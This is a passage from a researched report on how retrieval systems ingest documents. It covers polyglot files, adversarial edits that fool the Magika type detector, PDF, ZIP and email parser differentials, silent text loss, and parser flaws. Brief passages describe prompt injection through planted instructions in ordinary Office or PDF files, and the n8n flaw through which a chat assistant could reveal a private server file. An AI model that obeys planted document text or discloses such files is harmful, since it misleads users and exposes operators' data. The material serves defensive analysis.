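PolyConv was trained on files from 13 formats, mainly images, archives, programs and scripts, but not PDF, Word, Excel or PowerPoint. Koch and colleagues say the Office formats in particular still need study as components of polyglots. PolyConv can also read only a limited amount of each file, so it might miss a second format deep inside a very large file. The researchers tried reading just the beginning and end of each file, but this did not improve the results because nearly all of their test files already fit within that limit.

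They also wrote fixed rules for spotting extra content in images. These missed 18% of the polyglots, and the researchers recommend them only where a neural network would be too slow. Rules work badly on scripts, which often lack a magic number. PolyFile and Polydet have the same problem because both rely on libmagic, which labels JavaScript and PowerShell, a scripting language for Windows, as plain text. When either tool reports "text" inside an image, an analyst can't tell from that label whether it is a harmless note or a working program.

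### Discarding the second format

A pipeline can defend against polyglots by rebuilding each file and leaving out whatever does not belong to the expected format. The advantage of this technique, called content disarm and reconstruction, is that the software doesn't have to identify the second format, or even detect that there is one.

Koch and colleagues built a tool of this kind for images, called ImSan. It opens the picture with Pillow, a common image library, and writes it to a new file without the metadata, such as the camera details. The new file also leaves out anything before, after or between the parts of the original picture. The researchers ran ImSan on 392 randomly chosen image polyglots, inspected the code of each new file by hand and found them all clean. They kept the sample small so that they could check the results themselves instead of relying on their own detector.

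Rebuilding works well for images because their content is simple to define. If the pixels are the same, the user has lost nothing visible. A Word document or PDF can legitimately contain comments, form fields, attachments and links, so rebuilding one requires deciding which of these the user needs. Koch and colleagues did not test any commercial products that attempt this. They recommend rebuilding files wherever a tool can do it reliably, and training a detector for the remaining formats.

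ImSan also has to open the suspicious image before cleaning it. Pillow has had security flaws, so the researchers advise running ImSan in an isolated environment.

Cleaning an image this way would remove a second format but keep any words in the picture. If the retrieval system then used optical character recognition, which extracts text from images, those words would still reach the index.

### Small edits that fool Magika

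A file can mislead a neural detector without having a second format. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested this on Magika and on Gmail's attachment scanning in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. The team had Gmail's permission and included Albertini and several of Magika's developers.

Gmail first runs a quick check for known malware on attachments. Magika and some older detectors then choose a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs, because running every scanner on every attachment would take too much computation. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another file type, the PDF may go to a scanner that isn't designed to detect PDF attacks.

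The researchers searched for small edits that would change the output of the published version of Magika. They began with 1,130 files, ten for each type that Magika then supported, and made edits without regard to whether the files would still open. Changing five bytes made Magika misidentify the file about 90% of the time. They then tested seven common formats, including PDF, DOCX and XLSX, and edited only bytes that can be changed without damaging the file. This attack succeeded 90% of the time with up to 13 changed bytes, and always succeeded when the number of changes was unlimited. Office files needed the most changes. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of any file, so 13 bytes is nearly 1% of its input, though a much smaller share of most files.

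The 90% figure measures how often Magika gave the wrong type. For Gmail as a whole, the researchers report a proof of concept with one malicious PDF, which Gmail delivered to a second account that they controlled. They had chosen a PDF that popular antivirus programs did not recognise. They also had to remove its extension, because Gmail appeared to send any file with a .pdf extension to the PDF scanner, whatever type Magika gave. Removing the extension made the attack less practical, since some computers need it to select a program to open the file.

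The attack was easy partly because Gmail was using the same model that Google had published, so an attacker could practise on an exact copy. Training a private model with the same design helped at first, because ten-byte edits that fooled the researchers' copy fooled the private model only 35% of the time. But when the researchers trained more copies and looked for edits that fooled all of them, the success rate climbed back towards its original level. Adding examples of the attack to the training data made the model resist edits of up to ten bytes, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and even a small drop affects millions of people at Gmail's scale. Resisting edits of up to 15 bytes lowered accuracy below 90%.

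The defence Gmail adopted scrambles the bytes with a secret key before Magika processes them. It uses a single round of AES, an encryption standard that normally uses at least ten. One round leaves enough of a pattern for the network to learn from, whereas more rounds made it noticeably less accurate. An attacker who doesn't know the key can still train substitute models, but edits that work on the substitutes seldom work on the real one. In the researchers' test, an attacker with large computing resources who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. The researchers do not claim it stops every attack. An attacker who could examine the private model directly would do better.

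The defence depends on a secret, so installing the public version of Magika does not provide it. Google released the code, so a company with enough suitable files could train its own protected model, but most users will presumably take the ready-made one. This should usually matter little in MarkItDown, which falls back on Magika's guess only when the filename's type fails, but a pipeline that relied on Magika alone would be more exposed.

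### Does any of this apply to retrieval systems?

The manufacturer's mail scanner could identify a supplier's attachment as a product photograph while the purchasing assistant's pipeline identifies it as a Word document. The scanner would then approve the photograph, and the pipeline would index the document. This is plausible because products check different clues in different orders. But there seems to be no published test of a polyglot in a working retrieval system, so the risk to retrieval systems is inferred from studies of browsers and malware scanners.

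The published version of the Oak Ridge study, by Koch and colleagues, comes closest to asserting it, describing polyglots as a problem for "generative AI web interfaces" that use a file's format to decide how to handle it safely. The summary of the 2024 version did not mention AI. However, the published summary reports results for detection tools and image polyglots, and no test of an AI interface.

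The closest demonstration involved a false type label. Many companies use n8n, a platform for automating work between applications, and some build RAG systems with it. In *Ni8mare* (Attias, 2026), the security company Cyera disclosed a flaw in how n8n handled the declared type of an upload. SecurityWeek explains that a false type led n8n to call the wrong parser. Techzine (2026) describes Cyera's example, a company knowledge base to which employees add documents through a web form. By declaring a false type, an attacker could make n8n load a private file from its own server into the knowledge base instead of a document, and then read that file by asking the chat assistant. Cyera reported the flaw on November 9, 2025, and n8n released a fix on November 18. The case shows that type confusion can change what a retrieval system indexes, but it leaves open whether a polyglot would do so, because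 the attack worked through the label and did not need a file with two formats.

Polyglots may matter less in retrieval than in malware. All 30 Oak Ridge samples concealed code or an archive. The code was dangerous because some program would run it, but a text extractor normally reads a script without running it. An attacker who targets the index needs the second format to contain text, and none of the published samples does that.

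Whether a polyglot helps an attacker also depends on where the check takes place. A malware scanner examines the file before extraction, so a polyglot could mislead it much as it misled the scanners in the tests. A prompt injection filter that screens the extracted text would receive the same words as the model whichever format the extractor used, so the attacker would gain nothing from the second format.

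A person reviewing the file is probably easier to deceive. In 2012, Dan-Sabin Popescu described an attack that needed no code, using a file valid as both a PDF and a TIFF image. As Koch and colleagues describe it, a customer opens the PDF, which authorises a bank transfer, and signs it digitally. The attacker then changes only the filename's extension and sends the file to the bank, where it opens as an image of the same form with a larger amount. The signature remains valid because the file's contents have not changed. If a retrieval pipeline received such a file instead of a bank, a lawyer could approve one version of a contract while the assistant answered questions from another. This too is an inference, and the pipeline would have to read the file as the second format and be able to extract its text.

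An attacker who only wants to get text into a model does not need a polyglot if nothing in the pipeline would stop an ordinary file, which may be why researchers have not tested one. *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (2025) describes planting instructions in ordinary DOCX, PDF and plain text files. Li misled chat assistants and coding agents with Office files that were each valid in only one format.

Some proposed defences for language models would not catch a polyglot. *Countermind* (2025), one such proposal, compares a document's magic number with its declared type and extension to prevent spoofing. This would catch a script that had only been renamed to look like a PDF, but a polyglot that was also a real PDF could pass because it would be correctly labelled as a PDF.

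A more promising precaution is for the pipeline to determine the file's type once and pass it to both the scanner and the extractor. If the type were wrong, the extractor might produce gibberish, but it would be reading the format that the scanner had checked. This requires a scanner that lets the pipeline set the type. Every scanner in Jana and Shmatikov's test ignored the extension and determined the type itself, and a company that buys its scanner and extractor from different vendors may have no way to make them agree. The precaution also would not help the lawyer, whose computer separately chooses which program opens the file.

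## Why do two parsers read different things in the same file?

Even when the manufacturer's scanner and text extractor both correctly identify the supplier's contract as a Word document, they may find different contents in it. Researchers call this a parser differential. Jana and Shmatikov's werewolf attacks relied on such differences. In a retrieval system, a differential could mean that the scanner checks one text while the model receives another, or that the index lacks a clause the lawyer approved.

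Parsers sometimes disagree because a format's specification, the document that sets out its rules, omits a rule or states it ambiguously. Two programmers can then both follow the specification and write parsers that read the same file differently. *My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of how programs read ZIP files, describes the ZIP specification as imprecise.

Old formats also accumulate optional features, which can conflict. In *Slippery ZIPs and Sticky Tar-Pits*, Larson (2025), a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, traces some of ZIP's complexity to the days when an archive might span several floppy disks. ZIP files still record disk numbers, although Python's standard ZIP library can't read an archive that spans disks. ZIP also allows other data in front of an archive, which lets a program carry its own files, and has an extension for very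 large archives. Larson explains that no program can accurately read a file that combines these two features in certain ways, so Python's library now rejects such files.

Parsers can also read a damaged file differently. Users expect software to open a slightly damaged document, so many parsers try to repair it, and their developers make different guesses about what the file should contain. *Topological Differential Testing* (Ambrose, Robinson and colleagues, 2020) examined PDFs that ended in unexpected places. A strict parser called caradoc reported an error and stopped, while the others kept reading and detected a problem only when they reached the end of the file.

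Many formats, including PDF, ZIP and email, also record the same fact in two places. If the copies differ, the result depends on which one a program reads.

### The index inside a PDF

A PDF is a collection of numbered objects, such as pages, fonts, images and blocks of text. *Digital Investigation of PDF Files* (Maiorca and Biggio, 2017) explains how a parser locates them. A section called the trailer identifies the object to start from, and objects refer to one another by number. The cross-reference table lists each object's position in the file.

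A program can find the objects in a PDF by using the file's cross-reference table or by searching the file for the marker that begins each object. The two methods don't always find the same objects. Adobe Reader ignores any object that the table omits, but PDFRate, a malware detector with its own parser, read those objects too.

Attackers could use this difference to disguise malware. Maiorca and Biggio describe an earlier study in which researchers added carefully chosen objects to malicious PDFs without listing them in the table. Adobe Reader skipped these objects, so the malware still worked, but PDFRate analyzed them and failed to detect the attack. A text extractor that also reads unlisted objects could index words that no PDF reader displays.

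The table can also be damaged. If its positions are wrong, a program that relies on them may find nothing where an object should be. Many PDF programs recover by searching the file for object markers and building a new table. This rescues otherwise unreadable documents, but it can also bring back objects the original table left out. PDF lets software save an edit by adding new objects at the end and leaving the old ones in place, so a damaged contract might contain both the old and the new price. A program that repairs the file has to choose between them, and two programs may choose differently.

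### ZIP's two sets of records

Parsers traditionally start with the list of contents at the end of a ZIP file, as heise online's *Archive abysses* explains, and use it to find the header in front of each part. Each part's name appears in both the list and the header, according to CrowdStrike's *Preventing Exploitation of the ZIP File Format*. A program that reads the file from front to back can use the headers alone.

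The two records can disagree even in a valid file. Larson points out that software can delete a part by removing it from the list while leaving the part itself in the archive. It can also add a new part without removing an older one of the same name. A program that uses only the headers may then find the deleted part, or mistake the old version for the current one.

Larson gives an example from software distribution. Python packages often come as ZIP files, which security tools scan for malware. The installer uv extracted these files differently from Python's standard library and the other common Python tools, a flaw since recorded as CVE-2025-54368. An attacker could have built a package with files that the scanners would miss and uv would install.

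"My ZIP isn't your ZIP" (You et al., 2025) compares 50 ZIP parsers written in 19 programming languages. Its testing program, ZipDiff, generates unusual ZIP files, gives each one to every parser and compares the results. The paper sorts the disagreements into 14 types, ten of them previously unknown, and constructs sample files for each. Of the 1,225 possible pairs of parsers, 1,221 disagreed on at least one type. Because the samples were deliberately ambiguous, this figure shows how easily an attacker could find two parsers that disagree, not how often ordinary ZIP files cause trouble.

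The finding also applies to newer Office documents, since they are ZIP archives. You et al. showed that they could spoof the content of an Office document and get files past secure email gateways. The lawyer and the assistant could therefore get different versions of the contract from a file that every component had correctly identified as DOCX. Gmail paid the researchers a bounty, and three projects, including LibreOffice, a free alternative to Microsoft Office, received official vulnerability numbers for the flaws they reported.

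DocWire's type detector usually identifies a Word file from the headers near the beginning, whereas an extractor may use the list at the end. If these records conflict, the detector and the extractor could identify the file as different types.

Some disagreements are harmless because no ordinary program can read the hidden content. On March 9, 2026, CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, warned that antivirus scanners could not read ZIP files with a certain false header. It withdrew the warning 15 days later. CERT/CC's *Retraction of "Antivirus and Endpoint Detection and Response Archive Scanning Engines"* (2026) explains that the standard extraction tools cannot read these files either, so an attacker would need a special program on the victim's computer. Python's ZIP library is one of the tools that fail, so an extractor built on it would presumably get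 an error instead of hidden text.

### Email attachments

Several programs also parse each email before anyone reads it. The mail server, virus filter, spam filter and recipient's mail program all have to separate the message from its attachments. They use a standard called MIME, which is also where MIME types come from.

In *Email Smuggling with Differential Fuzzing of MIME Parsers*, Andarzian, Meyers and Poll compared how four open-source programs read email: the mail server Postfix, the virus filter ClamAV, the spam filter SpamAssassin and the mail program Evolution. They generated test emails with two tools. The first tool produced 448 emails that at least one of the other three programs read differently from Evolution, and the second tool produced 349.

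The researchers traced the differences to 15 causes. For example, when an email had two conflicting headers of the same kind, Evolution used one and SpamAssassin used the other. Evolution, SpamAssassin and ClamAV decoded some attachments in three different ways, although the standard has a clear rule for the characters that caused this. In one badly corrupted email, Evolution tried to repair the headers, while Postfix treated most of the invalid lines as part of the message.

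Few of these differences helped an attacker. The researchers sent harmless text that each filter is supposed to catch and checked whether it arrived. Three of the eight differences they found for SpamAssassin let the text through, one of them only for Evolution users. Nine differences affected ClamAV, and none of the six that the researchers could test let the text through. Both filters caught the test text in the badly corrupted email. The researchers suspect the filters may also examine messages before parsing them, which would make the filters harder to fool than their parsers alone.

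Jianjun Chen, who also worked on the ZIP study, and other researchers published a study of commercial email services in 2024. According to Black Hat's *Inbox Invasion* (2025), a summary for a security conference, they tested 16 attachment detectors used by services such as Gmail and iCloud, along with seven mail programs, including Outlook. They found 19 new ways to hide an attachment from a detector, and every service and program they tested was vulnerable to some of them. Google and Apple acknowledged the reports.

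A company that feeds its email into a retrieval system adds one more parser to this chain. That parser might extract an attachment that the mail filter missed. It might also miss an attachment that a buyer can open in Outlook, and the assistant would then answer without it.

### What several parsers reveal together

If a file opens in one program, that is only weak evidence that it follows the rules of its format. Ambrose and colleagues ran several parsers on 120 PDFs, most of which an independent team had designed to break the rules. The team judged 82 of them non-compliant and 38 compliant. A tolerant parser called mutool read 101 of the files without an error message, so it must have accepted at least 63 that broke the rules. Another parser, Caradoc, accepted only 17, so it must have rejected at least 21 that were compliant.

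The researchers got better results by flagging a file if at least two of four parsers reported an error, which gave 92% precision and 97% recall. Flagging every file would have caught all the non-compliant ones, but with only 68% precision.

Robinson (2020), in *Looking for Non-Compliant Documents Using Error Messages from Multiple Parsers*, went further by using the specific errors each parser reports. The method needs only a varied set of parsers and two collections of files, one mostly compliant and the other with many more bad files. It doesn't require a program that understands the PDF specification, which Robinson describes as ambiguous in places.

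The first collection had 9,000 PDFs from the internet. The second had about 1,000 "dangerous" PDFs that tested the limits of the format. A separate team checked every file by hand and found that about 80% of the internet files and just under half of the dangerous ones were compliant. Robinson ran 22 parser commands on each file, some of them different functions of the same program, and sorted their output into 955 kinds of error message. Even compliant files could set off errors, and one such file produced seven messages from four programs, including PDFium, which Chrome uses to display PDFs.

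Robinson then calculated how often each message occurred in each collection. Let pₖ be the share of files in a collection that produced message k. The score of file f for that collection is:

L(f) = the product, over all 955 messages, of pₖ if f produced message k, or 1 − pₖ if it did not

The test compares the file's scores for the two collections:

λ(f) = L(f) for the dangerous files ÷ L(f) for the internet files

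A high λ means the file's errors are more typical of the dangerous collection. Suppose a message occurs in 2% of internet files and 20% of dangerous ones. Producing that message multiplies a file's λ by 10, while not producing it multiplies λ by about 0.82. Multiplying the probabilities treats the messages as independent, which is wrong because one fault can cause several errors. Robinson considers this acceptable for sorting files, but not for stating how certain the result is.

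Among the internet files, the method scored 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that a randomly chosen non-compliant file would have a higher λ than a randomly chosen compliant one 95% of the time. Among the dangerous files, the method scored 0.80. Robinson concludes that for files like these, error statistics alone are probably not enough and the format needs to be examined more closely. The scores may also be slightly high because Robinson calculated the message frequencies from the same files used in the test.

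The parsers mostly gave different information, so Robinson recommends using as many as possible. Running one program in several ways added little. If resources are limited, it is better to choose independently developed programs.

Robinson's test finds files that break the format's rules, but some of those files are merely untidy and would not mislead a model. Two extractors can also return different text from the same PDF without either reporting an error, and the test would not detect this. A retrieval pipeline would have to compare the extracted text as well.

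### Strict rejection and its cost

The most direct remedy is to reject any file that breaks the format's rules or that programs could read in more than one way. According to Larson, the developers of the parser with the fewest disagreements in the ZIP study had deliberately made it reject many ambiguous files. But it can't open some ZIP files that other programs can.

Rejecting ambiguous ZIP files turned out to affect very few software packages. Before the Python Package Index, the main public source of Python software, began rejecting them, its staff checked the 15,000 most downloaded projects. Of the 13,468 that published ZIP files, eight had a problem, or about one in 1,700. Some of the problems involved the list of its files that every package must contain. Installers were supposed to compare this list with the package's contents, but no popular installer did. The index gave developers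 time to correct faulty lists. Larson reports that rejections rose after the new rules took effect, but that they caused no major disruption to popular packages.

The same policy would reject a much larger share of PDFs. Even a perfect checker would have rejected about 20% of Robinson's internet files, because they were non-compliant, and Caradoc would have rejected far more. When Ambrose and colleagues ran Caradoc on more than 200,000 ordinary government PDFs, it accepted only 21%, while four more tolerant parsers accepted between 95% and 99%. The researchers counted any error message as a rejection, although some programs reported an error and still read the file successfully.

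Package developers can correct a faulty file and have a reason to upload it again, but a purchasing department can't expect a supplier to repair an old price list that opens normally in every PDF reader. If the pipeline rejects the price list, the assistant will lack information that the staff need. It therefore seems more practical to reject files for narrow features that ordinary documents rarely use, such as duplicate names in a ZIP file, than to require compliance with a whole specification. A company could first run the rule on its existing files, as the Python Package Index did, to see how many it would reject.

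Another remedy is for the scanner and the extractor to share one parser. They would then examine the same content, and the pipeline could still accept imperfect files. But a bug in that parser would affect both, and the company could no longer use disagreements between them as a warning. Sharing a parser also wouldn't make the scanner and extractor read files the way Word or Adobe Reader does. No single parser could match what every email user sees, since Andarzian and colleagues found that Evolution and Thunderbird displayed some messages differently.

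Chen (2026), in *Defensive Handling of MIME Parsing Ambiguities in Email Delivery*, proposes that receiving mail systems parse each message twice, once strictly and once as tolerantly as common mail programs do. The system would scan every attachment that either parse found, and normally quarantine the message if the tolerant parse found something different. A few kinds of fault, such as directly conflicting headers, would lead to rejection or quarantine by default. Chen warns against aggressive repairs, which can change a message's meaning, and recommends limits on processing because parsing everything twice makes it easier for an attacker to overload the system. The proposal was an early draft for the organisation that sets internet standards, and it expired in September 2026. It contains no measurements of how many attacks it would stop or how many legitimate messages it would delay.

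A retrieval system could scan files this way, but it should not index everything that either parser finds. Extra content only gives a scanner more to check, but if the system indexes text that only one parser found, the assistant could quote a deleted clause or a planted sentence to a buyer. A safer design would scan the combined content and hold the document for review if the parsers disagreed about its text. Chen suggests that mail systems start by only logging such disagreements, which would also let a company see how many of its ordinary documents a stricter rule would delay.

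## When does text disappear without an error?

If a pipeline has only one parser and that parser returns half a document, the pipeline indexes that half and loses the rest without an error, because it has no other output to compare. A company that runs two parsers on every contract can notice when their outputs disagree.

### Files that never reach the index

A missing file should be the easiest loss to notice, because a program can usually detect when it fails to open something. Unstructured accepts DIF, an old spreadsheet exchange format, if the file has Unix line endings. A DIF file with Windows line endings causes an explicit "unsupported file type" error. LlamaIndex's loader would instead read an unrecognised file as plain text.

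Azure AI Search reports an error when a file is encrypted, has an unsupported type, exceeds the size limit or takes too long to process, according to Microsoft's list of indexing errors. If an administrator has set it to tolerate some failures, Azure skips documents that timed out on later runs so that it can process the others.

The record of that error may not last long. Azure keeps the history of the 50 most recent runs, according to Microsoft's guide to indexing stored files. Elsewhere, Microsoft gives the example of starting a new run five minutes after the last one finishes. On that schedule, if the runs are short and don't repeat the error, the record could be gone in a little over four hours.

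### Scans and wrong encodings

A scanned contract opens normally and is readable to a person, but its pages are images, so a text extractor returns nothing unless someone has added a text layer. Microsoft's *Indexer troubleshooting guidance for Azure AI Search*, which mainly covers problems that produce no error message, warns that scanned PDFs yield no text in the standard pipeline.

Optical character recognition (OCR) can recover the words, but it can also fail silently. According to a contributor on Microsoft's support forum, a weaker source than product documentation, SharePoint users see no error, warning or status when OCR fails or SharePoint skips it. The file still enters the search index, but without the text from its pages.

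Plain text can also lose characters if a program uses the wrong encoding, the rule that matches bytes to characters. Azure reads text as UTF-8 unless the file starts with a marker for another encoding. If the text appears to be UTF-16, Azure issues a warning but continues.

LlamaIndex's loader has a riskier default, which is to ignore any bytes it cannot decode. Suppose an old Windows text file gives a pressure range as "10–15 bar". In the usual Windows encoding for English, the dash is a byte that is invalid by itself in UTF-8, so a program that reads the file as UTF-8 and ignores errors will return "1015 bar".

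### Parsers that stop partway

A parser can also return the beginning of a document and fail before the end. While developing a detector for malicious PDFs, Liu, Liu and colleagues (*Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, 2025) counted how often this happened with six existing parsers. Their test collection included many malformed files, and they recorded an error whenever a parser stopped early.

| Parser | Written in | Early stops |
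|---|---|---|
| MuPDF | C | 238 |
| QPDF | C++ | 592 |
| Poppler | C++ | 632 |
| pdfminer | Python | 937 |
| pdfrw | Python | 4,640 |
| borb | Python | 5,971 |

Borb stopped early about 25 times as often as MuPDF. The researchers say the Python parsers failed because they rely on the cross-reference table, which can be wrong in a malformed PDF.

The paper gives no exact number of files for this test. Its two datasets contain about 65,000 PDFs, so if every parser processed all of them, MuPDF stopped early on about 0.4% and borb on about 9%. Roughly half of the PDFs were malicious, and a purchasing department's files should cause far fewer failures, so the ranking of the parsers is more useful than their failure rates.

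The researchers' own parser, Poir, never stopped early, but it didn't necessarily recover everything. When a PDF refers to an object that doesn't exist, Poir creates an empty one. This makes sense in a malware detector, which must examine as much of the file as possible, but in a retrieval pipeline the same repair could hide an error that would have revealed missing text.

Some services cut documents short on purpose. Azure limits the number of characters it extracts from each document to 32,000 on the free tier, 64,000 on the Basic tier and 4 million on the Standard tier. At about 3,000 characters a page, the Basic tier would index roughly the first 21 pages of a manual and discard the rest. Azure issues a warning when it does this, but warnings do not stop a run, and Microsoft notes that even a run marked "Success" can have details worth checking.

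### Pages that go missing

Losing a page from the middle of a document is harder to notice than losing the end. In *AdaParse*, Siebenschuh, Hippe and colleagues (2025) consider this the most severe of the parsing failures they studied, which also include scrambled words and corrupted chemical formulas. They found it in the parser that was otherwise the most accurate.

Researchers who wanted to extract text from scientific papers to train language models tested six parsers on 1,000 PDFs that had been created digitally. They measured coverage, the share of pages each parser retrieved. Marker had the highest coverage, at 96.7%, and GROBID the lowest, at 81.0%. The other four, including the popular libraries PyMuPDF and pypdf, retrieved between 91% and 93%. At 92% coverage, a 50-page document would lose four pages on average.

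Marker retrieved the most pages but did not come first on any of the study's measures of text quality. PyMuPDF scored best at matching the correct word sequences but retrieved only 91.3% of pages. A company that chose its parser by text accuracy alone could therefore pick one that omits more pages. The study tested scientific papers, many with equations and several columns, so the figures may differ for contracts and manuals.

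### Text that the pipeline deletes

Text can be lost even after it has been extracted. The geoscience system mentioned earlier discards nearly empty pages, which would include a page that contains only a safety limit in large type. An extractor may also omit the footers and text boxes of a Word file. As with the expiry date in the supplier's contract, neither step would raise an error.

Azure can also drop metadata, such as a custom label that gives a contract's expiry date. It stores a metadata value only if the index has a field with the right name. Otherwise, in the words of Microsoft's guide, the value is "extracted during indexing but silently discarded".

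### What happens to a failed file

When a parser does report an error, the pipeline can stop, continue after recording the failure, or continue without reporting it. Popular products have different defaults.

LangChain's *DirectoryLoader*, which loads a folder of files, has a setting called silent_errors that is off by default, so one unreadable file stops the entire load. This makes the problem obvious, but a developer with one corrupt file among thousands has a good reason to turn the setting on. By default, LlamaIndex's loader reports the error, skips the file and continues with the rest, as an answer in the LlamaIndex community forum explains. If nobody is watching the screen, such as when the load runs overnight on a server, somebody has to save the error messages and read them later.

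Microsoft's Azure guide is inconsistent about what the indexer does when it reaches an unsupported type of file, such as an audio recording. One passage says that it stops immediately by default. Another says that it reports an error and moves on, but may stop if there are enough errors. An administrator can set the behaviour explicitly and then test it with an unsupported file. A separate Microsoft troubleshooting guide recommends tolerating no failures in production, though one bad file can then hold up all the documents behind it.

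Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases, a hosted RAG service, reports totals for each ingestion job, including the number of documents that failed (AWS, *IngestionJobStatistics*). AWS added records for individual documents in June 2024. Before that, customers had only basic statistics (AWS, *Knowledge Bases for Amazon Bedrock now offers observability logs*, 2024).

Customers have to turn these logs on. AWS's *Monitor knowledge bases using CloudWatch Logs* lists the possible file statuses, including "ignored", "embedding failed" and "partially indexed". The log also gives a reason for each ignored or failed file, and for a partially indexed file it gives the number of passages the service could not create. On AWS re:Post, Amazon's support forum, a customer with more than 700 files reported that a job had failed with only an internal error message. The customer then turned on the logs and found that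 a single file was responsible.

None of these reports covers a parser that drops a page and finishes normally. In that case, the service records a success because the parser returned no error.

### A missing page in a manual

Suppose a manufacturer has indexed a 240-page manual for a hydraulic press. Page 31 gives the maximum working pressure as 210 bar. Page 87 lowers the limit to 160 bar if the press runs for more than eight hours without a break. The parser drops page 87, and the ingestion job finishes without an error.

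A technician asks the assistant what pressure to use for an overnight run. If the full manual were in the index, the passage from page 87 might have a similarity score of 0.84 and the passage from page 31 a score of 0.79. The model would receive both and could give the lower limit. Because page 87 is missing, the passage from page 31 ranks first, and the model gives that passage's maximum, 210 bar, as the answer and cites the manual.

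When a passage is missing from the index, the search still runs normally and returns the next closest passage instead. The number of results stays the same, and a score of 0.79 looks like a good match. Nothing in the index shows that the missing passage would have scored higher.

Checking the citation doesn't help much either, because page 31 does give 210 bar. Software that compares answers with the retrieved passages would also approve this one, since the passage supports it. To catch the error, the technician would have to know about page 87 already or read far enough in the manual to find it.

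The loss would be easier to notice if the manual contained nothing else about pressure. A careful model might then reply that it could not find a limit. But the technician could take this to mean that the manual doesn't set one.

### How extraction errors affect answers

*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a test, OHRBench, to measure how much extraction errors matter. The test has 1,261 PDFs from seven fields, including law, finance and equipment manuals, and 8,498 questions about them. Human annotators corrected the text of every page, so the researchers could run the same RAG system on correct text and on the output of real extraction tools.

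The retrieval score measures how much of the necessary evidence appeared in the top two passages, and the answer score measures how closely the wording matched the correct answer. The table gives both scores out of 100 for correct text and for three of the tools. The last three columns break down the answer score by where the evidence was in the document.

| Text in the index | Retrieval | All answers | Plain text | Tables | Charts |
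|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected by people | 70.0 | 36.1 | 45.0 | 34.6 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.2 | 31.1 | 40.6 | 31.1 | 19.0 |
| MinerU | 50.1 | 30.0 | 41.4 | 28.5 | 9.3 |
| Marker | 56.6 | 29.5 | 40.1 | 28.1 | 10.0 |

The best tool, a model that reads page images, lowered the answer score by 5 points, or 14%. The scores are low even with correct text, partly because the researchers used small language models that are now old, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the scores themselves.

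The closest test of missing content is charts, which MinerU and Marker cannot read. With MinerU, the answer score fell by 72% for charts and 8% for plain text. A user who tested the system with a few questions about ordinary paragraphs might conclude that extraction was working well.

Zhang and colleagues also deliberately damaged the documents with watermarks, background marks and distorted letters, then extracted the text again. At the most severe level, where errors affected the evidence for more than 60% of the questions, most search methods and language models lost nearly half of their performance. Semantic search was no more resistant than keyword search. A larger language model was somewhat less affected, since it can sometimes infer a misspelled word, but no model can recover a page that is missing from its input. *Lost in OCR Translation?* (2025) cites MultiOCR-QA, a separate multilingual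 test in which character errors also significantly reduced the accuracy of answers.

General measures of text accuracy are a poor guide to these effects. MinerU's text was closer to the correct text, character by character, than Marker's, yet Marker's retrieval score was higher. Siebenschuh and colleagues give the example of "hyperthyroidism" and "hypothyroidism", which are about 87% similar by one common measure but name conditions that need opposite treatments.

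### Checks that expose missing text

The easiest check is to count files. Oracle's *Getting a Data Ingestion Job's Details in Generative AI Agents* describes separate counts for ingested, failed and ignored files. If a company submits 1,200 files and the service reports 1,185 ingested, 5 failed and 7 ignored, three are unaccounted for. Some mismatches are harmless. According to Microsoft's troubleshooting guidance, an index can be slow to update its count, and one file can become many entries. Comparing lists of filenames is more reliable, because a missing file and a duplicate can cancel out in a total.

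The pipeline can detect a loss like the one in the press manual by comparing the number of pages in the PDF with the number that produced text. This requires an extractor that tracks page numbers, and blank pages will cause some false alarms.

Page count is a poor measure of text quality. Siebenschuh and colleagues replaced the text layer in 15% of their PDFs with the output of common extraction tools, to imitate text layers degraded by poor OCR. PyMuPDF's coverage fell only from 91.3% to 90.8%, but its score for matching the correct sequences of words fell from 51.9 to 42.0.

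Checking the length of the extracted text can catch some of the pages that a page count misses. AdaParse, a system built by Siebenschuh and colleagues, first extracts each document with the fast parser PyMuPDF and uses simple measures such as character count to check whether the result is usable. If it isn't, the system sends the document to Nougat, a slower parser that reads images of the pages. When the researchers limited Nougat to 5% of the documents, AdaParse processed papers 17 times as fast as Nougat alone, with about the same accuracy. A company could use the same approach to run OCR only on documents that seem to need it.

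Text length is most useful when checked page by page, because losing one page of the press manual would shorten the total by only about 0.4%, too little to notice. OHRBench's pages averaged 1,034 tokens, so a page of a text-heavy manual that produced only 20 is worth checking, although it may just contain a diagram. If the length of a document's extracted text exactly matches the service's limit, the end is probably missing.

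These checks all run before or during indexing, and most of them would miss a sentence that the cleaning step removed. To test the whole pipeline, someone can choose sentences from the original documents and search the index for them. The SharePoint forum answer calls searching for known text one of the only practical ways to confirm that OCR worked. This test covers only the chosen sentences, so it makes sense to pick ones whose loss would do harm, such as a pressure limit or a price's expiry date, and to include some from tables and final pages. The search should look for the exact words in the stored passages. Asking the assistant is less reliable, because it could answer correctly from another document even if the passage is missing.

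## Can a crafted document compromise the ingestion software itself?

Someone who sends the manufacturer a crafted contract may want the assistant to give a buyer a false answer. That attack works through the document's text, even if the parser has no bugs. The sender may instead want to attack the server that reads the contract. A flaw in the parser might let them read private files, contact other computers on the company's network, run a program or tie up the processor.

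The second kind of attack needs neither a language model nor a user's question. It takes effect during parsing, so screening the extracted text for prompt injection would come too late. Apache Tika's *Security Model* tells operators to assume that a hostile file may "crash, hang, or take over the parsing process".

The two harms can overlap. Some flaws make a parser copy a private file from the server into the text it extracts. The pipeline then indexes that file, and someone who can query the assistant may be able to read it, as in Cyera's demonstration on n8n.

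### References to outside resources

XML, a text format used inside many document formats, lets a file refer to material stored elsewhere. If a parser follows these references in an attacker's file, it may open private files on its own server or send requests to machines the attacker could not reach directly. This attack is called XML external entity (XXE) injection.

Tika had an XXE flaw in its handling of XFA, an XML format for forms inside PDFs. Ubuntu's *USN-8324-1* (2026) warns that an attacker might use it to obtain sensitive information or send malicious requests to internal systems. The project released a fix in August 2025, but its first advisory was incomplete. Four months later, Allison explained in *CVE-2025-66516* (2025) that the flaw was in Tika's core, not its PDF module, so anyone who had updated only the PDF module was still exposed.

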